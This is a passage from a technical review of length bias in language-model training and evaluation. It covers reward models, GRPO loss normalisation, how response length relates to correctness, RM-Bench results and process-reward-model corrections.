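Responses can lengthen in training even without a learned reward model, which also qualifies the claim that reward models are the main source. *Ring-Zero* (2026) attributes this lengthening partly to a loss that gives longer responses more weight.

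### Same optimiser, different prompts and rewards

Yin and colleagues ran the cleanest recent test of how a reward model affects length, varying only the prompts and the reward while keeping the training algorithm fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time, for 60 updates. The prompts were mathematics, web questions or chat, and the reward came from a verifier or from the same Skywork model that Li and colleagues used. The objective had no drift penalty to hold the policy near its starting length.

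On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, response length hardly changed. The base model's median response was 466 tokens, and every trained model's median was between 433 and 557. Lengths varied much more on AlpacaEval.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 accuracy | Median AlpacaEval length (tokens) | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 71.6% | 668 | 4.3% | 26.5% |
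| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 434–440 | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6% | 434–440 | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 400 | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6% | 528 | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 665 | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 729 | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The most informative comparisons are between runs trained on the same prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model lengthened AlpacaEval responses by about 90 tokens when the training prompts were web questions, but shortened them by about 35 when the prompts were mathematical. The reward model's effect on length therefore depended on the prompts, as the covariance formula would suggest, since an extra paragraph can earn more reward in a reply about travel than in a solved equation.

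Yin and colleagues say the reward-model runs lengthened responses on open-ended prompts, but on AlpacaEval only the chat run's median was higher than the base model's, by 9%. The base model is a poor baseline for length because it often fails to stop. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its responses reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Training taught the policy to finish its responses as well as to write longer ones, so the chat run's median on Arena-Hard was 58% higher than the base model's (970 tokens against 613), while its mean was 26% lower (1,062 against 1,444).

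Accuracy on mathematics did not fall. The chat run used no reference answers, and only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet its mathematics accuracy came within a point of the verifier-trained run's. An error analysis traced the gains to better reasoning rather than tidier answer formats. The verifier-trained run scored slightly higher on the AIME, a harder competition, with 14.3% against 11.7%. Training with the verifier first and then on chat gave the highest MATH500 accuracy, 83.2%, along with 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

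### How much of the open-ended gain is length?

The chat run's responses were longer than those of the verifier runs and won far more often, so their length could explain the wins. On AlpacaEval, the chat run's raw win rate was 68.8%, compared with 30.8% for the run with a verifier on mathematics, a gap of 38 points. Controlling for length narrows the gap to 31.3 points. By this estimate, length accounts for a little under a fifth of the advantage.

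Arena-Hard has a similar adjustment, called style control, which discounts length and markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It lowered the chat run's score from 79.4% to 77.0% and the verifier run's from 64.2% to 62.8%, so the gap shrank by only one point, from 15.2 to 14.2.

These adjustments are estimates, and some of their results are hard to interpret. The half-chat run had almost the same raw AlpacaEval win rate as the chat run, 68.1%, and shorter responses, yet length control lowered its score by 14.1 points and the chat run's by only 7.6. The chat run's lead over the verifier run was smaller when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses instead of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the judge for the main results, but it was still 13.0 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The chat run also led when Yin and colleagues repeated the training on a larger Qwen model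 and on a Llama model.

Longer responses explain part of the gain, but most of it seems to come from something else that the reward model detects. The 2023 result on WebGPT was quite different, with almost no gain remaining at equal length. However, the two studies adjust for length differently, one on the reward and the other on a judge's verdicts.

Yin and colleagues saw far less growth in response length than Li and colleagues did with the same reward model. Li and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of 60, used different prompts, and started with models already trained to hold a conversation. They also used GRPO, which can magnify small differences in reward. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference. But a reward model's length bias alone does not determine how long a policy's responses become.

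## When answers can be checked, are longer responses more often correct?

Researchers can use a verifier to compare length with correctness without relying on a reward model. Most of the length in these comparisons is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In mathematics, a verifier usually checks only that answer, which may be a single number after ten thousand tokens of reasoning. Findings about reasoning text therefore do not carry over directly to the long final replies that people and reward models judge on AlpacaEval.

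Whether longer responses are more often correct depends on which responses one compares. Across problems, longer responses are usually less accurate, because hard problems require more steps. Across models, or stages of one model's training, longer reasoning can accompany higher accuracy. Among responses to the same problem, shorter ones tend to be correct more often.

### How all three can be true

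Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics and saves two checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model writes many responses to every problem, and the developer splits each problem's responses into a shorter half and a longer half. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy, shorter half | Accuracy, longer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
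| First checkpoint | 500 | 40% | 43% | 37% |
| Second checkpoint | 2,000 | 60% | 68% | 52% |

Between the checkpoints, length quadrupled and accuracy rose by 20 points. Yet at the second checkpoint, the shorter half of responses is 16 points more accurate than the longer half. Both can be true because the later model is more skilled and may have learned to check its steps, which takes more words, but two responses from the same checkpoint differ mostly in luck. An unlucky start can take a lot of text to repair.

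The developer can't tell from either comparison what would happen if they changed the length. Making the first checkpoint write 2,000 tokens would not give it the second one's skill, and cutting the second off at 500 tokens might remove the checking that made it better. Length can still help with selecting responses, because picking at random from the shorter half would give 68% accuracy instead of 60%, whatever the reason short responses do better. A preference for short reasoning could therefore improve best-of-N selection but still be a bad target for training.

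Many studies report the average length of correct and wrong responses instead of accuracy at each length, which makes the same relationship look weaker. If the shorter and longer halves of responses at the second checkpoint average 1,400 and 2,600 tokens, and length is unrelated to correctness within each half, the 16-point gap in accuracy between the halves becomes a 10% gap in average length, with correct responses averaging 1,920 tokens and wrong ones 2,120.

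### Hard problems take more working

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, trained five models with GRPO and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B's average response was longer on the sets where it was less accurate: 1,384 tokens on MATH-500 (83.3% correct), 2,418 on the AMC competition (80.7%), and 4,142 and 4,370 on two years of the harder AIME (29.1% and 22.4%). Qwen3-4B showed the same order. The three weaker models' responses were also shortest on MATH-500, but their lengths otherwise followed difficulty less closely. Qwen2.5-3B's responses were longest on the AMC, where it was also most accurate.

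Any study that pools responses to different problems mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length, regardless of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth groups but only 44.4% in the longest. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. The paper concludes that an unusually long trace is a sign that these models are struggling and getting worse. That may be right, but the longest group probably consists largely of hard problems, so accuracy would fall even if length made no difference on any single problem. Two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, had roughly the same accuracy at every length.

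*MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry questions with symbolic checks, has a similar limitation. It groups responses by the share of attempts that succeeded. For its ten best models, responses are much longer on questions where every attempt failed than on questions where every attempt succeeded, but the questions where every attempt failed are also likely to be the hardest.

Reasoning can also be long because the model keeps writing after it has found the right answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) counted how many times the right answer appears in a reasoning trace, and found that both this count and the trace's length rise with difficulty. A model that reaches the right answer three times has written a good deal of text after first finding it. The verifier gives no extra credit for that text, and the model can still switch to a wrong answer while writing it.

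### Longer reasoning across models and training stages

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with a verifier, is the best-known case of length and accuracy rising together. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and DeepSeek linked this to the model's improving ability to solve hard problems.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, saw the opposite when they trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on short Python exercises, each with three tests. The average validation score, which is mainly the share of tests passed, rose from 0.487 to 0.884 for Qwen and from 0.609 to 0.884 for GLM, while median response length fell for both. Early in training, the models often wrote long, repetitive reasoning and ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so shorter reasoning may have helped by leaving room for the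 program. Plesner and colleagues did not measure how often the models ran out of tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from finishing answers and how much from writing better code.

Accuracy can also improve without responses getting longer. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, training with a verifier raised MATH500 accuracy by eight points while the typical response stayed about the same length.

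Whether a model gains from writing more or less seems to depend more on its starting point than on any general rule, since a model that skips steps can gain from longer responses and one that runs past its limit can gain from shorter ones. Lin and colleagues also compared ordinary GRPO with a version whose reward favored short correct responses and long wrong ones. The new reward improved MATH-500 accuracy for both Qwen2.5-3B (from 47.4% to 49.8%) and Qwen3-14B (from 83.3% to 85.1%), but the smaller model's average response grew from 1,764 to 1,984 tokens while the larger model's shrank from 1,384 to 1,217.

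### Several responses to one problem

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this for mathematics and graduate-level science questions and found that shorter reasoning traces were generally more accurate. The effect was stronger on harder mathematics problems. For every model in the study, the share of steps that belonged to failed approaches predicted errors more consistently than length did. This suggests that long reasoning is often wrong because it contains more failed approaches, not because length itself does harm.

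In *Re2*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AMC and from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model with extensive RLVR training, on the AIME. Longer responses were correct less often, both across each dataset and on individual problems of varying difficulty.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the values of $k$ for which two equations have exactly one common solution. Both responses note that the first equation describes a circle and the second a line, which must touch the circle at a single point. The shorter response works out the line, sets its distance from the circle's center equal to the radius, and gets the right answer, 77. The longer one works out the same line, but then reconsiders, moves $k$ to the wrong coordinate, derives a different line and continues with it.

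To test whether a bad start causes the failure, Wang and colleagues cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length. They had the model continue from each fragment and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when it started the problem afresh. Relative drops of more than a quarter, and of more than three quarters, became more common as the fragment got longer. For most wrong responses, accuracy already fell significantly when the model continued from just the first 20% of the text.

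This is better evidence than a correlation, because the problem and the model stay the same and only the opening text changes. It also shows that the trouble starts before the response gets long. But some of the drops in accuracy that pass the threshold will be due to chance, since each accuracy figure comes from a limited number of continuations. Running the same test on fragments of correct responses would show how many.

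Wang and colleagues also trained models that could abandon an attempt and start again. Their correct, wrong and abandoned reasoning did not differ much in length. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 43.0% when trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The restarting model may make several attempts before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from extra computation. But the result fits the idea that wrong reasoning usually runs long because the model keeps trying to correct a bad start.

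Length is a weak clue to whether any one response is correct. In a case study in *SEER* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's failed responses to one problem had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones. With medians that close, many correct responses could well be longer than many wrong ones.

### Is there a best length?

Shorter responses aren't always better, since the shortest would contain no reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) looked for the best length for each question. It measured how many standard deviations each response's length was from the average length of correct responses to that question, then calculated accuracy at each distance.

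The relationship between length and accuracy depended on question difficulty. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest, where extra tokens helped little. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer.

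The drop in accuracy among short responses usefully corrects the claim that shorter is better, but the method itself creates part of the peak. Length is measured from the average of the correct responses, so they cluster around zero by construction. If a question has only three correct responses, none of them can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations from their own average, so any response farther out must be wrong. Questions with few correct responses therefore lower accuracy at both ends. The study also covers only lengths the model produced on its own, and a very short response may be a guess on a problem the model couldn't start.

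Direct evidence that shortening reasoning lowers accuracy is mixed. In one of the tests by Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B scored 4.2% on the 2025 AIME when trained with a reward that only discouraged long correct responses, compared with 7.7% for ordinary GRPO. This is a difference of about one problem out of 30. On MATH-500 and the AMC, the same reward did better than ordinary GRPO. The clearest harm comes from a hard limit that cuts a response off before it states an answer.

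### Correct and wrong responses during RLVR

Training with a verifier made responses longer in several runs, even though wrong reasoning tends to be longer and such training should discourage it. When Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO, reasoning grew steadily longer, and wrong responses were noticeably longer than correct ones. In the responses they read, self-correction and changes of strategy became more common as training went on, and many failed attempts were efforts to extend or patch a flawed beginning.

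Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, recorded a more extreme case. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a verifier and some guidance from a larger model, and limited responses to 12,000 tokens. Correct responses got longer during training, but their average length stayed below about 4,000 tokens. The average for wrong responses rose much more sharply and then mostly fluctuated between 9,000 and 12,000.

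The set-up accounts for part of this gap. Correct responses lost reward once they passed 8,000 tokens, but wrong ones scored zero at any length, so, as Chen and Pang note, the reward did not discourage wrong responses from growing. The limit also makes some long responses wrong by definition. The problems included in each average also change over time. As Lin and colleagues point out, when a model learns to solve a hard problem, its long responses move from the wrong group to the correct one. The curves come from a single run, so they show that wrong responses can grow almost to the limit, but not how often they do.

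### The length effect inside GRPO

One cause of long wrong responses lies in the original GRPO loss. The algorithm gives each response an advantage, then averages over the response's tokens. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the policy being updated, divided by the probability when the policy wrote it. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token with a weight proportional to $A_i/\ell_i$, so the longer the response, the weaker the push on each token.

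In this example, a group of four responses has two correct and two wrong. The verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. In the last column, the divisor is fixed at 4,000 instead of being each response's own length.

| Response | Length (tokens) | Advantage | Weight per token, original loss | Weight per token, fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 400 | +1 | +0.00250 | +0.00025 |
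| Correct, long | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, short | 400 | −1 | −0.00250 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |

Under the original loss, each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. Suppose a model generating a response token by token reaches a point where one token leads to a short wrong response and another leads to a long one. Training pushes the first token down ten times as hard, so the model becomes relatively more likely to produce the long response. Among correct responses, the same division by length favors shorter ones.

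Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. It doesn't divide by response length, so every token of every wrong response in a group gets the same penalty, as in the last column of the table. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They report that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens, with about the same reasoning accuracy.

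With a fixed divisor, however, every token counts equally, so a long response has more total influence than a short one. *Ring-Zero* attributes part of the lengthening it observed to a loss that favors long responses in this way. Dividing by each response's own length gives whole responses equal weight, but then each token in a long response counts for less.

Dividing the loss by response length is also only one of several influences on how long responses become. Chen and Pang averaged their loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each response, and the wrong responses still grew almost to the length limit. Plesner and colleagues averaged within each response, and their models' responses got shorter.

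The difference arises when the algorithm turns the verifier's rewards, which ignore length, into updates, so it is not length bias in a reward model. The same loss can also be used with scores from a reward model, and then both the loss and any length bias in the reward model can affect length. A developer whose policy becomes wordier under the original GRPO loss should therefore repeat the run with a fixed divisor before attributing all of the growth to the reward model.

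## Do reward models choose wrong answers because of their length?

Length bias is most clearly harmful when it leads a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. For questions with a checkable answer, an experimenter can test for this by preparing four responses to each question: short and correct, long and correct, short and wrong, and long and wrong. The opening example, 15% of 80, already includes all but the short, wrong response. Suppose that response is "14" and the reward model gives it a score of 0.6.

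| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (12) | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong (14) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Correctness then adds 0.5 points and padding adds 1.3 throughout the table. The four responses form six pairs, which test different things.

| Pair | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Short correct, short wrong | Whether the reward model recognises the correct answer |
| Long correct, long wrong | The same, when both responses are long |
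| Short correct, long correct | The effect of length on correct answers |
| Short wrong, long wrong | The effect of length on wrong answers |
| Short correct, long wrong | Whether a preference for long responses can outweigh correctness |
| Long correct, short wrong | Whether a preference for short responses can outweigh correctness |

This reward model ranks the long correct response above the short wrong one by 1.8 points, but it also ranks the long wrong response above the short correct one by 0.8. It would get a perfect score on a test that only compared long correct responses with short wrong ones. If padding instead lowered the score by 1.3 points, the long correct response would score −0.2 and lose to the short wrong response, "14", while the short correct response would easily beat the long wrong one. A test that includes only one of these two pairs can therefore miss a bias, or even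 make it look like skill.

The full design also shows whether length has the same effect on correct and wrong answers. The effects may differ, since a longer explanation can make a mistake easier to spot.

### Long correct answers against short wrong ones

Fein and colleagues ran part of this design on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and picked one correct and one wrong solution to each. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution with much more explanation, making it at least two to three times as long without changing the answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477.

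Five reward models scored all three. Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of 2025. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the RewardBench 2 team. The fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. The table gives each model's accuracy, which is the share of questions on which it scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one. A reward model with no length bias would have the same accuracy in both columns.

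| Reward model | Concise correct against wrong | Verbose correct against wrong | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from wrong when the solutions were about equally long. Its 83.7% on verbose solutions is the second-highest figure in the table, and almost all of it must come from preferring the longer text. The four newer models did much better on concise solutions and worse on verbose ones. Each question used the same wrong solution both times, so padding the correct solution made AllenAI-Llama-8B switch to the wrong one on at least a quarter of the questions.

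When a reward model starts by scoring correct solutions well above wrong ones, the drop in accuracy understates how much padding reduces that lead. If the lead is normally distributed across questions, with the same spread in both comparisons, AllenAI-Llama-8B's fall from 81.2% to 56.2% means that padding removed about four-fifths of its average lead. Under the same assumption, Skywork-Llama-8B lost about a third of its lead.

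### Did curated training data cause the penalty?

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to eliminate a preference for wordy responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes curation with a broader aim. The team collected 40 million public preference pairs, many with unreliable labels, and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. People labeled a small part of the data, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labeled more pairs, using the human-labeled ones as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. No step the team describes targets length, and they attribute their models' resistance to stylistic bias to better labels.

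One step could still have produced a preference for short responses. After each of eight rounds, the developers looked for pairs that the current reward model misjudged and added similar ones to the training data. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs they looked for was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

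A pair that the model got wrong brought in up to eight similar pairs, while one that it got right with 95% confidence brought in only one. Similarity depended on the prompt and on the qualities a good response should have. If an early reward model favored long responses, its mistakes would cluster on prompts that call for brevity, and this rule would add more pairs with such prompts. This is a conjecture. Checking it would require the lengths of the winning and losing responses after each round.

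The results also suggest that the data are only part of the explanation. All three Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 13.9 points, so the underlying language model must matter too. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which another team trained, had the largest penalty. Driss and colleagues showed that filtering can reverse a dataset's length preference, which makes the data a plausible cause, but none of these studies trained the same reward model with and without the curation and compared the penalties.

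### Why the same models seem to favor length elsewhere

The newer models' positive pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 seem to contradict the penalty. The table compares them with the within-prompt correlations that Fein and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The pooled figures are rank correlations and the within-prompt figures are ordinary correlations, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

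| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

Reward and length can have a positive pooled correlation even when the reward model penalizes length. As before, the reward is $r = q + a\ell$, where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words. If quality rises by $b$ points per hundred words across the responses in the benchmark, reward rises by $b + a$ points per hundred words. With $b = 2$ and $a = -1$, responses of 100, 200 and 300 words with quality scores of 2, 4 and 6 get rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a perfect positive correlation. But padding the last response to 400 words without improving it lowers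 its reward from 3 to 2.

RewardBench 2 mixes factual questions, mathematics, safety and precise instructions, so differences between prompts also affect the pooled correlation. This correlation also ranks the newer models in the wrong order. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a higher pooled correlation than either of the larger Skywork models, but it penalized verbose solutions much more.

The GSM8K correlations are harder to reconcile with the penalty, because they compare responses to the same question and are close to zero for all four newer models. One possible reason is that ordinary attempts at a problem probably differ in length much less than a 171-word solution and its 477-word rewrite. A relationship between length and correctness among these attempts could also hide a penalty. Or the reward models may penalize padding much more than length that comes from extra solution steps. Whatever the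 reason, the penalty could greatly affect a policy that pads its solutions but have very little effect on best-of-N selection among ordinary ones.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment includes no long wrong answers, so it can show that a preference for short responses outweighs correctness, but not that a preference for long ones does. DeBERTa would presumably score a padded wrong solution above a concise correct one most of the time, since it favors long text and its scores don't separate right solutions from wrong ones, but Fein and colleagues did not test this. The experiment also can't show whether the newer models penalize padding differently when the answer is wrong.

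Fein and colleagues also don't report checking whether the verbose rewrites were still correct. A small language model that adds 300 words to a solution can easily add a mistake, and a reward model should lower the score if it does. Such mistakes could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. To account for AllenAI-Llama-8B's drop, they would have to affect at least a quarter of the rewrites, and Skywork-Llama-8B would have to have left most of them unpenalized, since its accuracy fell by only 7.5 points on the same text. Clumsy writing could also explain part of the result, and people would mark that down too.

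### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing long wrong answers. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good and a bad response. In mathematics and code, both responses came from repeated attempts by GPT-4o, and reference answers or tests showed which was correct. In chat, the researchers planted factual errors in GPT-4o's responses, and people confirmed the errors. In safety, the bad response either refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one.

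Every response comes in three styles. The most elaborate is detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarized that version to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the good response with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups. Normal accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, Easy accuracy on pairs in which the good response is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy on pairs in which the bad response is more elaborate.

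In one of the paper's examples, adding a short clause to a wrong answer makes it outrank a correct one. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

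In 2024 the best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a Normal accuracy of 74.7% but a Hard accuracy of 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. On Hard pairs it chose the correct response 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

Length can't be the only reason for these failures. In chat, concise correct responses average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones 406, but in code the averages are 503 and 623. One of the three Hard pairings also compares detailed plain text with detailed Markdown, which often differ mainly in formatting. Formatting therefore probably contributes more than length to the poor result in code. A separate score for concise correct responses against detailed plain-text wrong ones would come much closer to isolating the effect of length.

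Many reward models still do poorly on the Hard pairs. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models before applying its own correction.

| Reward model, uncorrected | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% |

The average is 52.5%, barely better than chance. However, scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. InternLM2-7B had a Hard accuracy of only 45.1% in the 2024 tests.

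### Two tests that disagree

The strongest reward models do much better than that. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published RM-Bench scores for their whole series, including the three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

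On RM-Bench, all three reward models are most accurate when the good response is more elaborate than the bad one, and least accurate when it is less elaborate. So they favor elaborate responses on this benchmark, though they penalized verbose ones on GSM8K.

The results may disagree partly because the test material differs. RM-Bench includes Markdown, which the GSM8K rewrites may not have added, and these scores average mathematics with chat, code and safety. The same reward model could well reward detail in a chat response and penalize it in the answer to a simple arithmetic problem.

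The results may also differ because of how the researchers made the responses. On GSM8K, the short solution is the original and the long one is a rewrite. In RM-Bench, the long formatted response is usually the original, and the short one is a summary that leaves material out. A reward model that scored original text higher than rewritten text would therefore appear to favor short responses on GSM8K and long ones on RM-Bench. Rewriting each response at its original length and checking whether the score changes could settle this.

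The RM-Bench scores also suggest that length and style most affect reward models that are bad at recognizing correct answers. From Normal to Hard pairs, accuracy falls by 8.5 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, which starts at 95.0%, and by 23.2 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which starts at 78.0%. A weak preference for elaborate text can decide a comparison when the reward model detects almost no difference in correctness, as in the Schrödinger's cat example.

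Giving correctness its own score does not solve this problem. Liu, Yao and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated good responses from bad ones on the safety prompts, but in mathematics and code, the scores for correct and wrong responses largely overlapped.

### Reward models that score single steps

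A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use it to find where the reasoning goes wrong or to choose among several solutions. In a common design, the model reads the problem and the solution so far, and its score is the probability it gives to a token meaning "correct" rather than one meaning "incorrect".

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of a reasoning step affects the score a process reward model gives it. They lengthened existing steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by repeating the text or by having a language model reword it at greater length. The same process reward model scored both versions and consistently gave the longer steps higher scores. Their plot shows a clear shift for the reworded steps, but they don't report the average gain per word or how many rankings changed.

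A process reward model that prefers long steps does not necessarily prefer long solutions. Zheng and colleagues follow earlier work in scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Padding every step can raise that score, but splitting the same reasoning into more steps creates more chances for one of them to score low. The model could therefore favor solutions with a few long steps and penalize those with many short ones.

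Their remedy, CoLD, replaces the score $r(x)$ of a step $x$ with

$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,\sigma(b(x)) - c\,\sigma(b(x)) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the length of the step, $\alpha$ sets a fixed penalty per token, and $c$ controls the strength of the rest of the correction. The function $b$ is a second model, the bias estimator, which should capture the wordy style that goes with length. Zheng and colleagues add random noise to its input so that it can't easily read the mathematical content.

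The full version trains the process reward model $r$ and the bias estimator $b$ together, so that the product $r(x)\,\sigma(b(x))$ predicts whether the step is correct. One extra loss term penalizes any correlation between $r$ and length, and another rewards correlation between $b$ and length. A simpler version freezes the process reward model and trains only the bias estimator.

The formula is not guaranteed to remove the bias. Its first two terms combine to $(r(x)-c)\,\sigma(b(x))$, so a higher $b$ lowers a step's score when $r$ is below $c$ but raises it when $r$ is above $c$. The training loss squares the correlation between $b$ and length, so $b$ could rise or fall with length. Only the fixed penalty is certain to count against longer steps, so whether the other terms reduce the bias has to be judged from the results.

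Zheng and colleagues had three language models write 16 solutions to each problem and used the process reward model to pick one. The table gives accuracy averaged over two sets of math problems, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, with the average length of the chosen solutions in brackets.

| Model that wrote the solutions | No correction | Fixed length penalty | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% (440) | 58.2% (398) | 61.5% (258) |
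| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% (445) | 48.4% (381) | 49.3% (308) |
| Muggle-Math-13B | 44.8% (350) | 44.7% (328) | 45.9% (276) |

The simpler version also worked on process reward models from other teams. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among Llama's solutions, the change raised accuracy on MATH500 from 45.0% to 49.0% and reduced the average length of the chosen solution from 595 to 331.

With CoLD, the process reward model chose solutions that were shorter and more often correct, as one would expect if a preference for long steps had been leading it to wrong solutions. But shorter solutions to the same problem tend to be correct more often, so any method that favors short solutions could improve accuracy, even if the original scores had no length bias. The fixed penalty in the table is too weak to rule this out, because it shortened the chosen Llama solutions by only 10%, compared with 41% for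 CoLD. A fairer comparison would strengthen the penalty until both methods chose solutions of the same average length.

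## What does extra length do to the accuracy of open-ended answers?

An answer to "What is 15% of 80?" is either right or wrong, and padding need not change which. A biography is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. It may make fifty claims, of which forty-six are true, and still omit the one fact the reader wanted. Each sentence added to it may introduce an error or supply something useful.

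This makes length bias harder to test for, because correctness has to stay the same while length changes. An experimenter can hardly add 200 words of new content to a biography without changing how much of it is true or how much of the person's life it covers.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

To score a long answer, researchers usually have a language model split it into short claims and check each one against Wikipedia or search results. Factual precision is the share of these claims that the evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in this one.

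Recall is the harder one to measure, because nobody can list every fact that belongs in an ideal answer. The usual workaround, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, is to choose a number K of true facts that the user wants and to give no credit for recall beyond it. For an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, *VERISCORE* (2024) uses

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

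and gives a score of zero if no claim is supported. The formula comes from an earlier evaluation method called SAFE.

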